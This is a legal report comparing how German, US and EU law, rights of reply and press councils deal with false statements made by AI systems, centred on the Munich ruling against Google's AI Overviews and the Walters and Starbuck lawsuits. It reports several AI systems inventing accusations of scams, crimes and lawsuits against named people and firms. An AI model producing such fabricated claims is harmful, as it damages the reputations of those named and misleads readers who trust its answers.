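German law treats a company that causes harm directly more strictly than one that only helps to spread what others wrote. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, put search engines in the second group because people need them to use the internet and no search engine can check every page it lists. A search engine has to act only when someone points out a violation that is obvious at first glance. In a 2013 case about autocomplete, the court had ruled that Google normally had to act only once it knew of a possible violation.

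Google asked the Munich court to treat AI Overviews in the same way. The court refused, mainly because the Overview was a new text. The Overview answered the question with "Yes", listed the features of the supposed scam and gave advice, in its own words and order. More importantly, it contained claims that none of the linked pages made. The first page it cited, a law firm's warning about a different company, did not mention the publishers. Google had introduced the system and only Google could influence it, so Google was responsible for the result.

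The court also reasoned that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, as it argued, nobody would be responsible for a false claim that takes some checking to disprove. The publishers couldn't sue the linked websites, because those websites had never made the claim. The court added that people don't need AI Overviews to use the internet, since a list of links already makes it manageable.

Google raised several other objections:

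| Google's argument | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| The publishers did not say which searches the order should cover | They attached copies of the Overviews, which was precise enough |
| Users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links | People who read only a newspaper's front page may take it at face value, and the same applies to an Overview. If users had to check every link, the feature would be much less useful |
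| The notices did not show an obvious violation | The violation didn't have to be obvious, because Google could compare its own text with the sources. It had not done so even after the notices |
| Customers had posted similar complaints online | Reviews by unknown people don't prove a claim, and these were about poor service rather than subscription traps |
| Machine learning had revised the text, so it no longer appeared | It could appear again, and Google had not signed a promise to pay a penalty if it did |
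| Any order should apply only in Germany | EU rules require other member states to recognise the judgment |

The fifth answer matters most to a company that runs a complaint channel. Even a successful technical fix did not end the case, because German courts normally want a signed promise backed by a penalty. The publishers' lawyer had asked for such a promise on 2 February.

The court did not decide whether Google's duty to check an Overview begins only when someone reports it. The publishers had reported theirs by email and through the form, and the email counted as notice even though Google replied that it couldn't process it. It is still safer for an outsider to use every channel, because another court may decide that the duty begins with the notice.

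The Digital Services Act's protection for hosting services did not help Google either, and the court added that the Act still lets national courts order a company to end a violation. An injunction may therefore be possible even if another court decides that AI answers are hosted content.

#### The claims that succeeded and the two that failed

Google had to show that most of the factual claims were true, because they could seriously damage the publishers' business, but it could not. The publishers also submitted a sworn statement that the supposed link to the other companies did not exist. PPC Land reports that the statement came from the Association of German Publishers and Booksellers.

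The sentence saying the shop was known for dubious business practices was harder to challenge, because the court classed it as an opinion, which German law protects strongly. The publishers still won on this point, since the opinion rested mainly on the false link. The court also gave Google's free speech less weight than a person's, because an algorithm had produced the opinion and it did not express anyone's conviction.

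The publishers' challenge failed for two of the claims in the AI answer. One was that they worked with a particular debt collection agency. Working with such an agency isn't disreputable in itself, so the publishers had to prove that the claim was false, but their sworn statement didn't mention it. Anyone preparing a sworn statement should deny each claim in the AI answer separately, including those that seem harmless.

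The other was that the publishers sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. The court ruled that neither Overview contained this and that readers could at most infer it. That is surprising, because the first Overview, which the judgment reproduces, ends with almost the same words. The court doesn't explain why it didn't count them, but it may be because they describe "a known scheme" without naming the publishers.

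#### The penalty and the appeal

If Google repeats the banned claims, the court can fine it up to €250,000 for each violation. It can also order the company's managers detained for up to six months at a time and two years in total. German courts usually apply such orders to any statement with the same core meaning, so new wording alone shouldn't let Google avoid a fine. The publishers would have to keep running and saving searches to find a violation, then report it and ask for the penalty. The state would keep the money.

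The judgment awarded no damages, because it came from preliminary proceedings meant only to stop the harm quickly. Google has to pay 80% of both the court costs and the publishers' legal costs.

*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) quotes Google as saying that the case is about "specific and narrow errors" and that it plans to appeal. No appeal decision seems to have appeared by early December 2026. An appeal in preliminary proceedings ends at the higher regional court, so the Federal Court of Justice could rule on AI Overviews only if one of the parties also brought a full lawsuit.

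### How far other German courts agree

A Hamburg court had already issued an injunction over an AI's statement in 2025. On 6 August that year, xAI's chatbot Grok replied to a user on X with a list of organisations described as dependent on state funding. The list included the campaign group Campact, and the reply stated that a high share of Campact's money came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly.

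LG Hamburg (2025) banned the claim on 23 September, 48 days after the post and without a hearing. The court ruled that xAI had adopted Grok's statements as its own by presenting them on the Grok account. It also rejected the idea that readers don't take an AI seriously. Grok's answers are presented as based on facts, so users may give them particular weight.

The order is only three pages long, and xAI didn't respond to the court when given the chance. The order shows how quickly an outsider can win when the company doesn't defend itself, but it is weaker evidence than the Munich judgment of how a contested case would end. Grok's reply was also a public post with a fixed address, which makes it easier to prove than a private chatbot answer.

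PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* reports that plastic surgeons applied to a Frankfurt court on 30 July 2025 for an injunction against Google over an AI Overview about penis enlargement surgery. One sentence suggested that surgeons cut through the penis itself, when they only loosen the ligaments that hold it in place. The court rejected the application on 10 September because the bullet points that followed described the operation correctly, so a reader of the whole text would not have been misled for long.

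The surgeons weren't named in the Overview, so they relied on competition law instead of defamation. They argued that Google was abusing its dominant position by putting patients off. The court accepted that a false Overview could unfairly obstruct other businesses, and it doubted Google's claim that it had no influence over what its AI writes. This may help a profession or industry that an AI answer misrepresents without naming anyone.

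Google won another case in Berlin four days after the Munich judgment. LG Berlin II (2026) concerned Overviews and answers in Google's AI Mode that named cheap imitations of branded perfumes. A perfume company argued that Google was using its trademarks to promote the imitations. According to *KI Flash* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm SKW Schwarz, the court found that users would see the text as a search result and not as Google's own advertising. Each statement linked to a page that supported it.

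The Munich and Berlin rulings are compatible because using a trademark and making a false statement are separate questions. SKW Schwarz suggests that both courts asked whether the text looked like a search result or like the company's own statement. An Overview that accurately summarises a false web page is a difficult case between the two. The Munich court's main reason would not apply there, but the court also held Google responsible for some accusations that may have come from customer reviews, because Google had put them in its own words.

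The organisation using an AI system can also be liable. In a judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer association, a court ordered a business offering beauty treatments to stop the AI chatbot on its website from making certain statements. The court allowed a further appeal. Consumer associations can bring such cases at their own expense, but they do so to protect customers, so anyone a chatbot has defamed will usually have to sue in their own name.

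### What a claimant has to prove in the United States

US defamation law varies by state, but a claimant generally has to prove that a false statement damaged their reputation and that the defendant published it, was at fault and caused harm. Each of these is harder to prove when a machine wrote the statement.

Publication means at least one person other than the claimant received the statement. Someone who finds a false accusation by asking ChatGPT about themselves has no case until they can show somebody else saw it. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who found the false murder story by asking about himself, would face this problem in an American court.

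The fault a claimant has to prove depends on who they are. A private person usually has to show negligence, meaning the company didn't take reasonable care. A public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning the company knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. A language model has no state of mind in the legal sense, so this test depends on what people at the company knew.

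Damages can cover lost income, harm to reputation and distress. Some states presume harm for especially serious accusations, such as committing a crime, while others require proof. In some states, a claimant has to ask for a retraction before claiming certain damages.

#### Walters v. OpenAI

The radio host Mark Walters lost his case against OpenAI even though ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement in an answer to someone else. In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open the link, then invented a summary that named Walters. Riehl didn't trust the answer and never published it.

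Walters sued OpenAI in June 2023. In May 2025 the Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, after both sides had gathered evidence. It found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and its earlier reply about the link. The court would also have ruled against Walters on fault and damages alone. He had not asked OpenAI for a correction before suing and had no losses to show.

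Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault because it marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it sometimes invented facts. The judge wanted evidence that someone at OpenAI had reason to know that this particular answer would probably be false. If general knowledge of errors were enough, an AI company would be liable for almost every false statement, however careful it had been. American defamation law doesn't currently hold a company liable just for selling a product it knows will defame some people, though some argue that the company should pay for that harm.

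Walters's case is a weak guide to others because its facts were so unfavourable to him. The only known reader was a sceptical journalist who already had other information about the lawsuit. A customer who reads a confidently worded summary above Google's search results, with no earlier sign of trouble, is in a very different position.

#### Starbuck v. Google

The activist Robby Starbuck has got further against Google than Walters did against OpenAI. On 24 July 2026 the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss his case. At this stage the court had to assume that his allegations were true and ask only whether they could support a claim. These are the main ones:

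| Date | What Starbuck alleges |
|---|---|
| 13 December 2023 | He posts on X that Google's chatbot Bard falsely links him to a white supremacist, and asks for a correction. A Google employee contacts him the same day |
| 22 February 2024 | He posts again and tags a senior director in Google's AI divisions, who then follows him on X |
| 24 February 2024 | The employee writes that she tried to help but failed, and that she has resigned |
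| 31 July and 12 August 2025 | Google's legal department receives written notices from him |
| 14 August to 17 October 2025 | Google's AI systems produce 22 false statements, including accusations of sexual assault and invented criminal convictions |
| 22 October 2025 | He sues |

Google argued that Starbuck had not identified who received the statements, shown actual malice or described any real damage. It did not argue that the statements were true. The court rejected Google's three arguments for now. Starbuck had mentioned two people who asked him about accusations they had read, and his fear of an attack was enough to count as emotional distress.

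Unlike the Georgia court, the Delaware court did not require anyone to have believed the accusations. It also refused to consider Google's warnings about AI errors, because it had no evidence of what the warnings looked like or who had seen them. The warnings may still help Google later in the case.

Starbuck alleges that Google's AI gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google deliberately designed it to harm people like him. Both allegations look weak because they rely on the AI's own statements, which it could have made up. The court accepted them only because they could be true, which is enough under Delaware's unusually low standard. Federal courts require claims to be plausible, so the same complaint might have failed there.

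The ruling therefore leaves open whether Google defamed Starbuck, and even whether an AI system's output can be defamation in law. Google accepted that it can, but only for this motion. Starbuck can now demand documents and question witnesses, which may show how many people received the statements and what Google did with his notices. His earlier case against Meta didn't reach this stage because Meta settled about three months after he sued.

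### How a notice changes the question of fault

The clearest difference between the two cases is whether the company had been warned. Nobody had told OpenAI about the false claim before Riehl received it. Starbuck says he warned Google repeatedly, and the court treated those warnings as possible evidence that people at Google knew of the problem and did nothing.

A notice is strongest as evidence when the AI later repeats the specific claim it reported. Four of the 22 statements, made on 15, 20, 21 and 27 August 2025, falsely placed Starbuck at the US Capitol riot. If the letters to Google's legal department identified this claim, Google would find it hard to argue that it didn't know. But neither side gave the court the letters. If the letters contained only a general complaint that the AI was lying about him, Google could reply that it had no way of knowing about a new accusation, such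 as the shooting its AI invented in October.

The 2023 posts have the same weakness, since they were about Bard and the statement linking Starbuck to a white supremacist isn't among the 22 in the lawsuit. The court still allowed them as evidence, partly because Google had merged Bard into Gemini, so Gemini might share Bard's faults.

The notice also has to reach the right people. A public figure who sues a company must eventually prove what the individuals responsible for the statement knew, not just what the company as a whole knew. Google argued that its lawyers don't control what the AI writes. The court did not accept this without evidence, but the argument could still succeed against someone whose letter reached only the legal department. It helps to ask the company in the letter to forward it to the team responsible for the product and to send back that team's reply.

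The company must also have had time to act. The first of the 22 statements came two days after the second letter, which is hardly enough time to build and test a filter, but the last came 66 days after it. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how the company could have fixed the problem, but the court did not require this. Unlike a company that never opened the complaint, one that had tried a reasonable fix and kept records of its tests would have a good answer at trial to an accusation of recklessness, even if the AI repeated the false claim.

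A precise notice should be even more useful to private people and small firms, because they usually have to prove only negligence. That could help Wolf River Electric, which tried Google's own tools before it sued. In Germany, notice matters more for damages than for an injunction, because only damages require the claimant to prove fault.

### Does Section 230 protect AI companies?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why a person defamed in a Facebook post can normally sue the user who wrote it but not Meta. The protection doesn't cover anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing the information.

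An AI company could argue that its model only rearranges text from websites in response to a user's prompt, and that others therefore provided the information. This argument is most convincing when an answer accurately quotes a false web page and links to it, and much less so when no source contains the accusation, as with the claim that Starbuck had shot a man and the claims about the Munich publishers.

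At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that text written by AI might fall outside Section 230. His remark isn't binding, and no US court seems to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's false statement about a person. The Georgia court did not need to decide this. Google's three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's case did not include Section 230, though Google may still raise it.

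If courts did apply Section 230, the company would generally keep its immunity even after someone notified it that a statement was false, unlike hosting services in the EU. The person harmed could then sue only whoever wrote the original claim, and would have no one to sue if the AI had invented it.

### The EU's new product liability rules

A new EU directive, 2024/2853, makes it easier to get compensation for harm caused by software, including AI systems. It replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

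A court can order the company to disclose evidence if the claimant has a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology is so complex that proving either would be excessively difficult. These rules could greatly help claimants against an AI company, which usually holds most of the evidence.

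However, the directive covers only certain kinds of damage, and only individuals can claim:

| Harm | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| An AI system's error injures someone | Yes |
| A false accusation causes an illness that doctors recognise, such as depression | Possibly, if the person can prove that a defect in the AI system caused it |
| An AI agent deletes someone's family photos | Yes, if restoring or recovering them costs money |
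| An AI agent deletes a company's customer database | No, because companies can't claim and the rules exclude data used for work |
| A false statement damages someone's reputation | No |
| A firm loses customers | No |
| Biased software rejects a job applicant | No, not for the discrimination alone |

Reputational loss isn't on the directive's list of damage. Its explanatory notes also exclude purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination unless they come with listed damage. Someone who becomes ill after a false accusation would face another obstacle, because under the notes software is a product but information is not. The company could argue that the harm came from the content of an answer and not from the software. Nobody can have tested this argument yet. National law still applies to all the excluded harms, so a person can still bring a defamation claim.

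The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have helped people suing under national rules that require fault by giving them access to evidence about high-risk systems and letting courts presume a link between the company's fault and what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so. A German firm that wants damages for a false AI Overview must therefore prove fault and loss under the ordinary German rules.

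### Cost, speed and what each case can achieve

| Type of case | What it can achieve | Time in known cases | Who can afford it |
|---|---|---|---|
| German injunction | An order to stop, backed by penalties | Frankfurt: 42 days from application. Hamburg: 48 days from the post. Munich: 115 days from the first notice | Many firms and some individuals |
| Full lawsuit for damages in Germany | Compensation and a lasting order | No known AI case, but usually a year or more | Firms with losses they can document |
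| US defamation lawsuit | Damages or a settlement | Walters: 23 months to lose. Starbuck: nine months to pass the first test | Wealthy claimants, or those whose lawyers work for a share of the damages |
| Claim under the new product rules | Compensation for injury, damaged property or lost private data | None yet | Individuals with a serious injury or an expensive loss |

In Germany, court fees and minimum lawyers' fees depend on the value the court assigns to the case. The Hamburg court valued Campact's case at €10,000. At the statutory rates, an injunction of that value costs the applicant roughly €1,500 if the court decides without a hearing, and the company has to repay this if it loses. If the company defends itself at a hearing and wins, the applicant pays both sides' costs, nearly €5,000 in total. Specialist lawyers often charge more than the statutory rate, and the winner can't recover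 the difference. A court may set a much higher value if a firm's whole business is at risk.

People on low incomes can apply for legal aid if their case has a reasonable chance of success, but it doesn't cover the other side's lawyers' fees if they lose. If a higher court later decides that the injunction was unjustified from the start, the applicant also has to compensate the company for any loss the injunction caused. That loss should be small if the order only stops Google from repeating a few sentences about one firm.

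American cases cost far more, because both sides demand documents and question witnesses before trial. A case that reaches trial can easily cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and each side normally pays its own lawyers even if it wins. Some lawyers will work for a share of the damages, but only if the likely award is large. Many states have laws against lawsuits meant to silence critics. An AI company may use these laws to seek early dismissal, and a claimant whose case is dismissed this way may have to pay the company's legal fees.

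Starbuck has a large audience and had already settled with Meta. Someone without money or publicity would find it hard to do the same, and even a strong case would take years. As of early December 2026, no US court seems to have ordered an AI company to pay damages for a chatbot's false statement about a person.

Where the harm happened also limits the choice. The Munich court confirmed that a firm can sue in the EU country where its interests are centred, even if the defendant is based elsewhere, so a small European firm can sue at home. But a German order is less useful against a company with no office or property in the EU. Since 2010, US law has barred American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that don't meet US free speech standards.

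An outsider who waits for a reply to a complaint can lose the right to a quick court order. German courts grant injunctions only in urgent cases, and the Munich courts generally expect an application within one month of the applicant discovering the statement. The publishers saw the Overview on 20 January, and Google didn't email them to ask for more information until 24 February, so they might have been too late if they had waited for that email before going to court. A lawyer's letter should therefore set a deadline of days rather than weeks. Going to court without sending a letter first is also risky, because a company that gives in immediately can ask the court to make the applicant pay the costs.

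American claimants have longer to sue, usually one to three years from publication depending on the state. Each new AI answer may start a new period, but courts have not settled this, so it is safer to count from the first answer.

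## Using the right of reply and press complaints as a model

Newspapers published false statements about people long before AI systems did, and many countries gave those people a right of reply, which is quicker than a lawsuit for damages. Press councils, which publishers often fund, handle complaints about newspapers and can ask a newspaper to publish a correction.

Both the right of reply and press complaints can already apply when a newspaper prints an AI error. It is much less clear how they would work for an AI system that writes new text for each reader.

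### Reply, correction and retraction

A right of reply lets a person respond to a published claim about them in their own words. *Abwehrmöglichkeiten bei Persönlichkeitsrechtsverletzungen durch die Medien* (2026), by the research service of Germany's parliament (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains the German rules. A person can reply only to a factual claim, not an opinion, and the reply may contain only facts. It can't be longer than the original text and must appear in the same place, even if that is the front page. The publisher can't change the reply but may add a note distancing itself from it. The person doesn't have to prove that the original claim was false.

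A correction is the publisher's own statement that it got something wrong. A German court can order one, but the person requesting it must prove that the claim was false and is still harming them. Sometimes the publisher only has to add a missing fact. If a newspaper accurately reported someone's conviction and a higher court later acquitted them, that person may be entitled to a second report about the acquittal.

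A retraction is the strongest form of correction because the publisher withdraws the whole claim.

Google's AI Overview falsely said that the attorney general had sued Wolf River Electric. In a reply, Wolf River could say "The attorney general has never sued us". In a correction, Google could say "We confused Wolf River with other solar companies". In a retraction, Google would withdraw the claim.

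A reply is usually the quickest of these to get, because nobody has to decide who is right. But readers then see two conflicting claims and may not know which to believe.

### Who can demand a reply, and how quickly

| Law or text | Who can reply | Time limit for asking | Time limit for publishing | Length and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, online journalism | A person or organisation affected by a factual claim | Without delay, and within three months of the text first appearing at the latest | Without delay | Not unreasonably longer than the claim, and directly linked to it |
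| France, daily newspapers (1881 law) | Anyone whom the paper names or makes identifiable | Three months | Three days | As long as the article, but at least 50 lines if needed and never over 200, in the same place and type |
| France, online services (2004 law) | Anyone whom the service names or makes identifiable | Three months | Three days | No longer than the original, up to 200 lines |
| Brazil (2015 law) | A person or organisation whose honour, name, brand or image the report attacks | 60 days from each publication | Seven days | The same prominence and size as the report |
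| Council of Europe, 1974 resolution | A person or organisation that disputes facts about it | A reasonably short time | Without undue delay | No longer than the correction needs, with the same prominence if possible |
| EU audiovisual directive, television only | A person or organisation harmed by incorrect facts | National law decides | A reasonable time | Suited to the original broadcast |

France has the broadest of these rights of reply, because a person can also reply to an opinion. A publisher who refuses a valid reply risks a fine of €3,750. In Brazil, a newspaper that has already published a correction may still have to publish a reply, and a judge should decide a disputed case within 30 days.

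Companies can use all of these rights, but not those in the GDPR. A solar firm in Lyon or São Paulo could reply to a false newspaper report about a lawsuit.

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, updated its 1974 text on the right of reply in 2004 to include online news services. The update recommends giving a reply the same prominence as the original article so that it reaches the same public with the same impact. It also recommends that publishers link the reply to any archived online copy of the article where possible. Neither text is binding, but the EU's audiovisual directive requires member countries to provide a right of reply or something equivalent.

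Courts can act quickly when a publisher refuses to print a reply. In a Bavarian case published by Gesetze Bayern (2024), the claimant applied on 15 November 2023 and obtained an order to print the reply 16 days later. The same court confirmed the order on 14 December, but an appeal court overturned it in 2024. If a publisher obeys such an order immediately, readers may see a reply that the claimant had no right to have published.

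### Free speech and the American alternative

Supporters of a right of reply argue that it adds speech instead of removing it. The newspaper keeps its article, readers hear the other side, and the state doesn't have to decide what is true. It also helps people who can't afford a lawsuit or advertising space to answer a national newspaper.

The US Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* in 1974. A Florida law from 1913 gave election candidates the right to reply free of charge in any newspaper that attacked their character or record. The Miami Herald had criticised Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the state legislature, and refused to print his replies. All nine judges found the law unconstitutional because it took the choice of what to print away from editors. They also reasoned that replies would take up space and printing time, so editors might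 avoid controversial subjects.

European human rights bodies generally accept a duty to publish replies, but they limit how countries enforce it. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Poland had violated a journalist's freedom of expression by criminally convicting him for ignoring a request for a reply.

Many American states use a different incentive, the retraction statute, which limits the damages a publisher has to pay if it corrects an error promptly or if the claimant never asked for a correction. The publisher can still refuse to publish a correction.

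State retraction laws differ in ways that matter for AI. In Minnesota, a newspaper generally has one week after a request to print a retraction on the same page and in the same type. If it does, the claimant can normally recover only specific financial losses. This law covers newspapers, so it probably doesn't help Google against Wolf River. California's law covers news publications and broadcasters and gives them three weeks. Texas's law is much broader and covers information transmitted by any means. A correction within 30 days of a request usually protects the publisher from punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish. Georgia's law prevented the radio host Mark Walters from seeking punitive damages against OpenAI because he hadn't asked for a correction before suing.

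In Texas, a correction has to appear in the same way as the original or be likely to reach substantially the same audience. A newspaper can easily do this, but an AI company may not know who read the false answer. It might therefore stop the error within 30 days and still not qualify for the protection.

### How press complaints work in the UK

The Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) handles complaints about most large British newspapers and their websites. Publishers fund it and join voluntarily. The Guardian, the Financial Times and The Independent are among those that haven't joined.

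1. The person complains to the newspaper or to IPSO, normally within four months of publication, or within a year if the article is still online. The code for editors, published by the Editors’ Code of Practice Committee (2026), requires newspapers to have a procedure for settling complaints swiftly. If IPSO sees a possible breach of the code, it gives the newspaper up to 28 days to reach a settlement.
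2. If that fails, IPSO investigates by asking both sides for evidence.
3. Its complaints committee decides whether the newspaper broke the code. A typing error normally isn't enough. IPSO's *A question of accuracy* explains that a newspaper breaks the rule on accuracy if it leaves a significant inaccuracy uncorrected or didn't take enough care before publishing.
4. If the committee upholds the complaint, it can require the newspaper to publish a correction or the full ruling, and it decides where.

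Placement is harder online than in print. IPSO's *Due Prominence in Digital Media* notes that many publications have no online corrections page and that readers can easily miss a post on social media. In one case IPSO reported, about a misleading headline on a "£73 charge", the publication put the correction at the top of the article and on its corrections page, and linked to it from the homepage for 24 hours. The correction reached people who opened the old article and some regular readers who didn't.

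#### How often complaints succeed

Press Gazette's *Telegraph recorded most Editors’ Code breaches in 2025* (2026) gives IPSO's latest annual figures:

| IPSO complaints in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Received | 6,534 |
| Investigated | 555 |
| Of those investigated: resolved with the complainant | 193 |
| Set aside because another complaint about the same article took the lead | 191 |
| Not upheld | 62 |
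| Not pursued by the complainant | 56 |
| Upheld | 53 |

On average, complaints about a possible breach took 81 days and others took 12. *Untrusted and unaccountable* (Sparkes and Chivers, 2026), written for Hacked Off, which campaigns for stricter press regulation, puts the average for rulings at five to six months. This is compatible with the 81-day average if that average includes complaints that newspapers settled early.

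IPSO described 68% of its 2025 investigations as ending well for the complainant. It seems to have added the 53 upheld and 193 resolved complaints and divided by 364, which leaves out the 191 complaints that were not the lead. The Press Recognition Panel, which decides whether British press regulators meet official standards, objects in *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO’s complaints process* (2026) that upheld and settled complaints were less than 4% of all those IPSO recorded. IPSO has never applied for the Panel's approval.

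A settlement isn't always a success for the complainant. Sparkes and Chivers argue that many people accept a token remedy because the process has exhausted them. They also count almost a thousand complaints that people abandoned in 2025, all but 56 of them before reaching an investigation.

The overall success rate of 1% is a poor guide to a strong complaint's chances, because many complaints come from readers who dislike an article, and hundreds can be about the same one. The Spectator received 469 complaints about seven articles. The committee upheld 46% of the 115 complaints on which it ruled for one side or the other. But IPSO had already filtered these cases, so someone with a new complaint can't expect the same odds.

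The Panel also criticises IPSO as a weak deterrent. IPSO has never fined a newspaper or opened a standards investigation, its strongest tool against serious failings, and it can't require an apology. It has also changed its rules so that it can reject more complaints without a written explanation.

IPSO's leaders defend it as a system that holds newspapers to account and is still improving. In IPSO's *10 years of regulated journalism*, chief executive Charlotte Dewar points out that publishers agreed to a new funding settlement in 2024. IPSO also took up concerns about a freelance journalist's articles in the Jewish Chronicle. Press Gazette reports that IPSO was satisfied because the newspaper had quickly removed the articles and apologised.

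Correcting an error in one article doesn't correct it in others, as a 2025 case shows. The Telegraph wrongly reported on its front page that one in 12 people in London was an illegal migrant, then repeated the claim in a comment piece. The Daily Mail also published it. IPSO upheld separate complaints about all three articles. An AI system could have used any of them as a source, so correcting only the first would have left the error in the other two.

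### Germany's press council

The German Press Council, the Presserat, is also voluntary. It can send a newspaper a notice, express disapproval or issue a reprimand. Newspapers should publish public reprimands and, online, link them to the articles concerned. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the council's code isn't legally binding.

Deutscher Presserat's *Rügen für Sylt-Video, KI-Bericht und Schleichwerbung* (2026) covers the 136 cases on the agenda of its March meetings. The council issued 19 reprimands, 32 disapprovals and 36 notices, and found one more complaint justified but took no action on it. In total, it found breaches in 65% of the cases. This rate isn't comparable with IPSO's much lower one, because it covers only cases that reached the meetings.

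The council has trouble with publishers that don't cooperate. The Berliner Zeitung reported that a group of Afghans missed a connecting flight to Germany because they were shopping, when the actual reason was that a wheelchair wasn't ready. Other media corrected the story and the council forwarded a complaint to the newspaper, but it left its article online unchanged. The council reprimanded it.

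Going to court at the same time can delay a complaint. The council paused a case about the newspaper Bild's 2024 reports on a party on the island of Sylt until related court cases had ended, and did not rule until March 2026.

Some councils also charge fees or set short deadlines. In Switzerland, organisations and people with a lawyer pay 1,000 francs, according to the Schweizer Presserat's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026). The Swiss council has cut the general deadline for complaints from three months to 20 days, but people directly affected still have three months.

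### When a newspaper prints an AI error

Press councils generally hold the publisher responsible, whatever tool its journalists used. The German council added this to its code in September 2024 (Deutscher Presserat, *Redaktionen auch für KI-generierte Inhalte ethisch verantwortlich*, 2024). South Africa's press council had said the same that January, according to Ndlovu's *Publications are responsible for AI errors* (2024). In *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?*, IPSO's standards policy officer, Steigenberger, confirms that IPSO's ordinary rules apply, including prompt correction and a fair opportunity to reply where appropriate.

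The affected outsider therefore has to prove only that the article is wrong, not that AI wrote it. This is a big advantage over a complaint to an AI company, because anyone can read the article.

In March 2026 the German press council reprimanded Business Insider over a supposed personal account of working from home with a small child. The article named a woman as its author, but an AI system had written it. Business Insider later deleted the article, but the council still found a serious breach, including of the duty to correct errors. Under the German code, a correction has to refer to the earlier false report, so quietly deleting an article isn't enough.

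By that standard, to correct the Wolf River error, Google would have had to remove the AI Overview and tell readers that the earlier claim was wrong.

Other cases show that AI can be hard to identify. In May 2025 The Telegraph published an article about a family, illustrated with photographs of other people. Readers suspected that AI had invented the story. IPSO's ruling in *Fraser v Telegraph* records that the newspaper denied using AI but admitted it couldn't verify the details. The ruling appeared on 2 March 2026, more than nine months after the article, though the newspaper had already apologised.

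Another complaint to IPSO was about a regional newspaper's online guide to a property law that doesn't exist. The complainant believed AI had written the guide, according to HoldtheFrontPage's *IPSO partially upholds complaint over court report*, which includes the complaint among related cases.

These cases are mostly about misleading readers. No press council appears to have published a ruling on an article in which AI invented an accusation against a named person. The Irish broadcaster Dave Fanning sued over such an article, and his claim would fit the press rules well. But many websites that publish AI-written news don't belong to any press council.

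AI also creates work for the press councils. In May 2026 IPSO received nearly 25,000 complaints about reports on comments by Misan Harriman, who chairs London's Southbank Centre, almost four times as many as it received in the whole of 2025. Ponsford (2026), in *IPSO notifies Information Commissioner over ‘AI-generated’ Misan Harriman complaints*, reports that IPSO suspected many of them were AI-generated. A person harmed by an article could easily have to wait while IPSO deals with these complaints.

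### Do these rights already cover AI answers?

In Germany, the right of reply probably doesn't cover AI search answers. Online, it applies only to services with journalistic and editorial content. In *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen*, a legal opinion for the German media regulators, Oster and Busch (2026) conclude that AI search answers are usually the search company's own content. But they don't consider the answers journalism, because no human checks them before they appear. On this view, Google is responsible for an AI Overview but doesn't have to publish a reply to it.

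Oster and Busch find a similar gap in the duty of care. German journalists have to check their facts to a professional standard, while an AI search engine has only the general duties that apply to everyone. Germany also has rules for services that select and present other people's journalism, such as a duty to explain how their algorithms work, but these mostly don't apply to AI search answers. Oster and Busch argue that this is the wrong way round, because the company is liable for its answers but doesn't have these extra duties.

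A German outsider may still be able to get a correction, because the right to one comes from the general civil code, which isn't limited to journalism. The outsider would have to prove that the AI's claim was false and still causing harm, and a court would have to decide what a correction should look like when the original text no longer exists.

France's online right of reply is more promising because it isn't limited to journalism. It covers services that communicate with the public online, which legally includes sending information at one person's request, as long as it isn't private correspondence. An AI Overview might qualify, but a chatbot conversation is a weaker case because it looks more like private correspondence. Google could also argue that the law is written for publications that have a director responsible for their content. No French court seems to have decided these questions,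 but a test case could be fairly quick because the service has only three days to publish the reply.

The other texts fit less well. The EU directive covers television, and the Council of Europe's 2004 text covers edited information that a medium publishes regularly. Brazil's law applies to media reports on any platform, so a complainant would first have to persuade a judge that an AI company is part of the media.

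In the United States, a law requiring replies in AI answers would have to overcome *Tornillo*. The Court's reasoning about the cost of space is weaker for AI companies, since space costs them almost nothing, but its objection to forcing a company to publish someone else's words remains. Courts haven't settled whether AI output is protected as speech in the same way as a newspaper article.

### What changes when there is no edition

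| What a newspaper has | How it helps a reply | What an AI system has instead |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed edition | The reply can appear in the same place as the article | New answers, each of which would need the reply added |
| Regular readers | Many people who saw the error may see the reply | People who may ask about someone only once |
| A fixed text | The person can answer the exact words | Wording that changes from one answer to the next |
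| A publication date | Everyone knows when the time limit starts | Many answers, each with its own date |
| An editor | Someone can consider the reply before the next issue | Software that writes the answer in seconds |

The most serious problem is the loss of a shared readership. A customer who cancelled a contract with Wolf River has little reason to search for the firm again, so a reply in later answers wouldn't reach them. A press reply is meant to restore some of the person's reputation, but a reply in an AI answer would mostly keep new readers from believing the error.

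Wording that varies between AI answers is easier to deal with if the reply addresses the claim instead of the exact sentence. "The attorney general has never sued us" would answer both versions that Wolf River saved. Germany's rules on ambiguous statements could still cause difficulties, because they allow a reply to an implied claim only if readers are bound to understand the text that way. If one AI answer states an accusation outright and the next only hints at it, the person might have a right to reply to the first but not the second.

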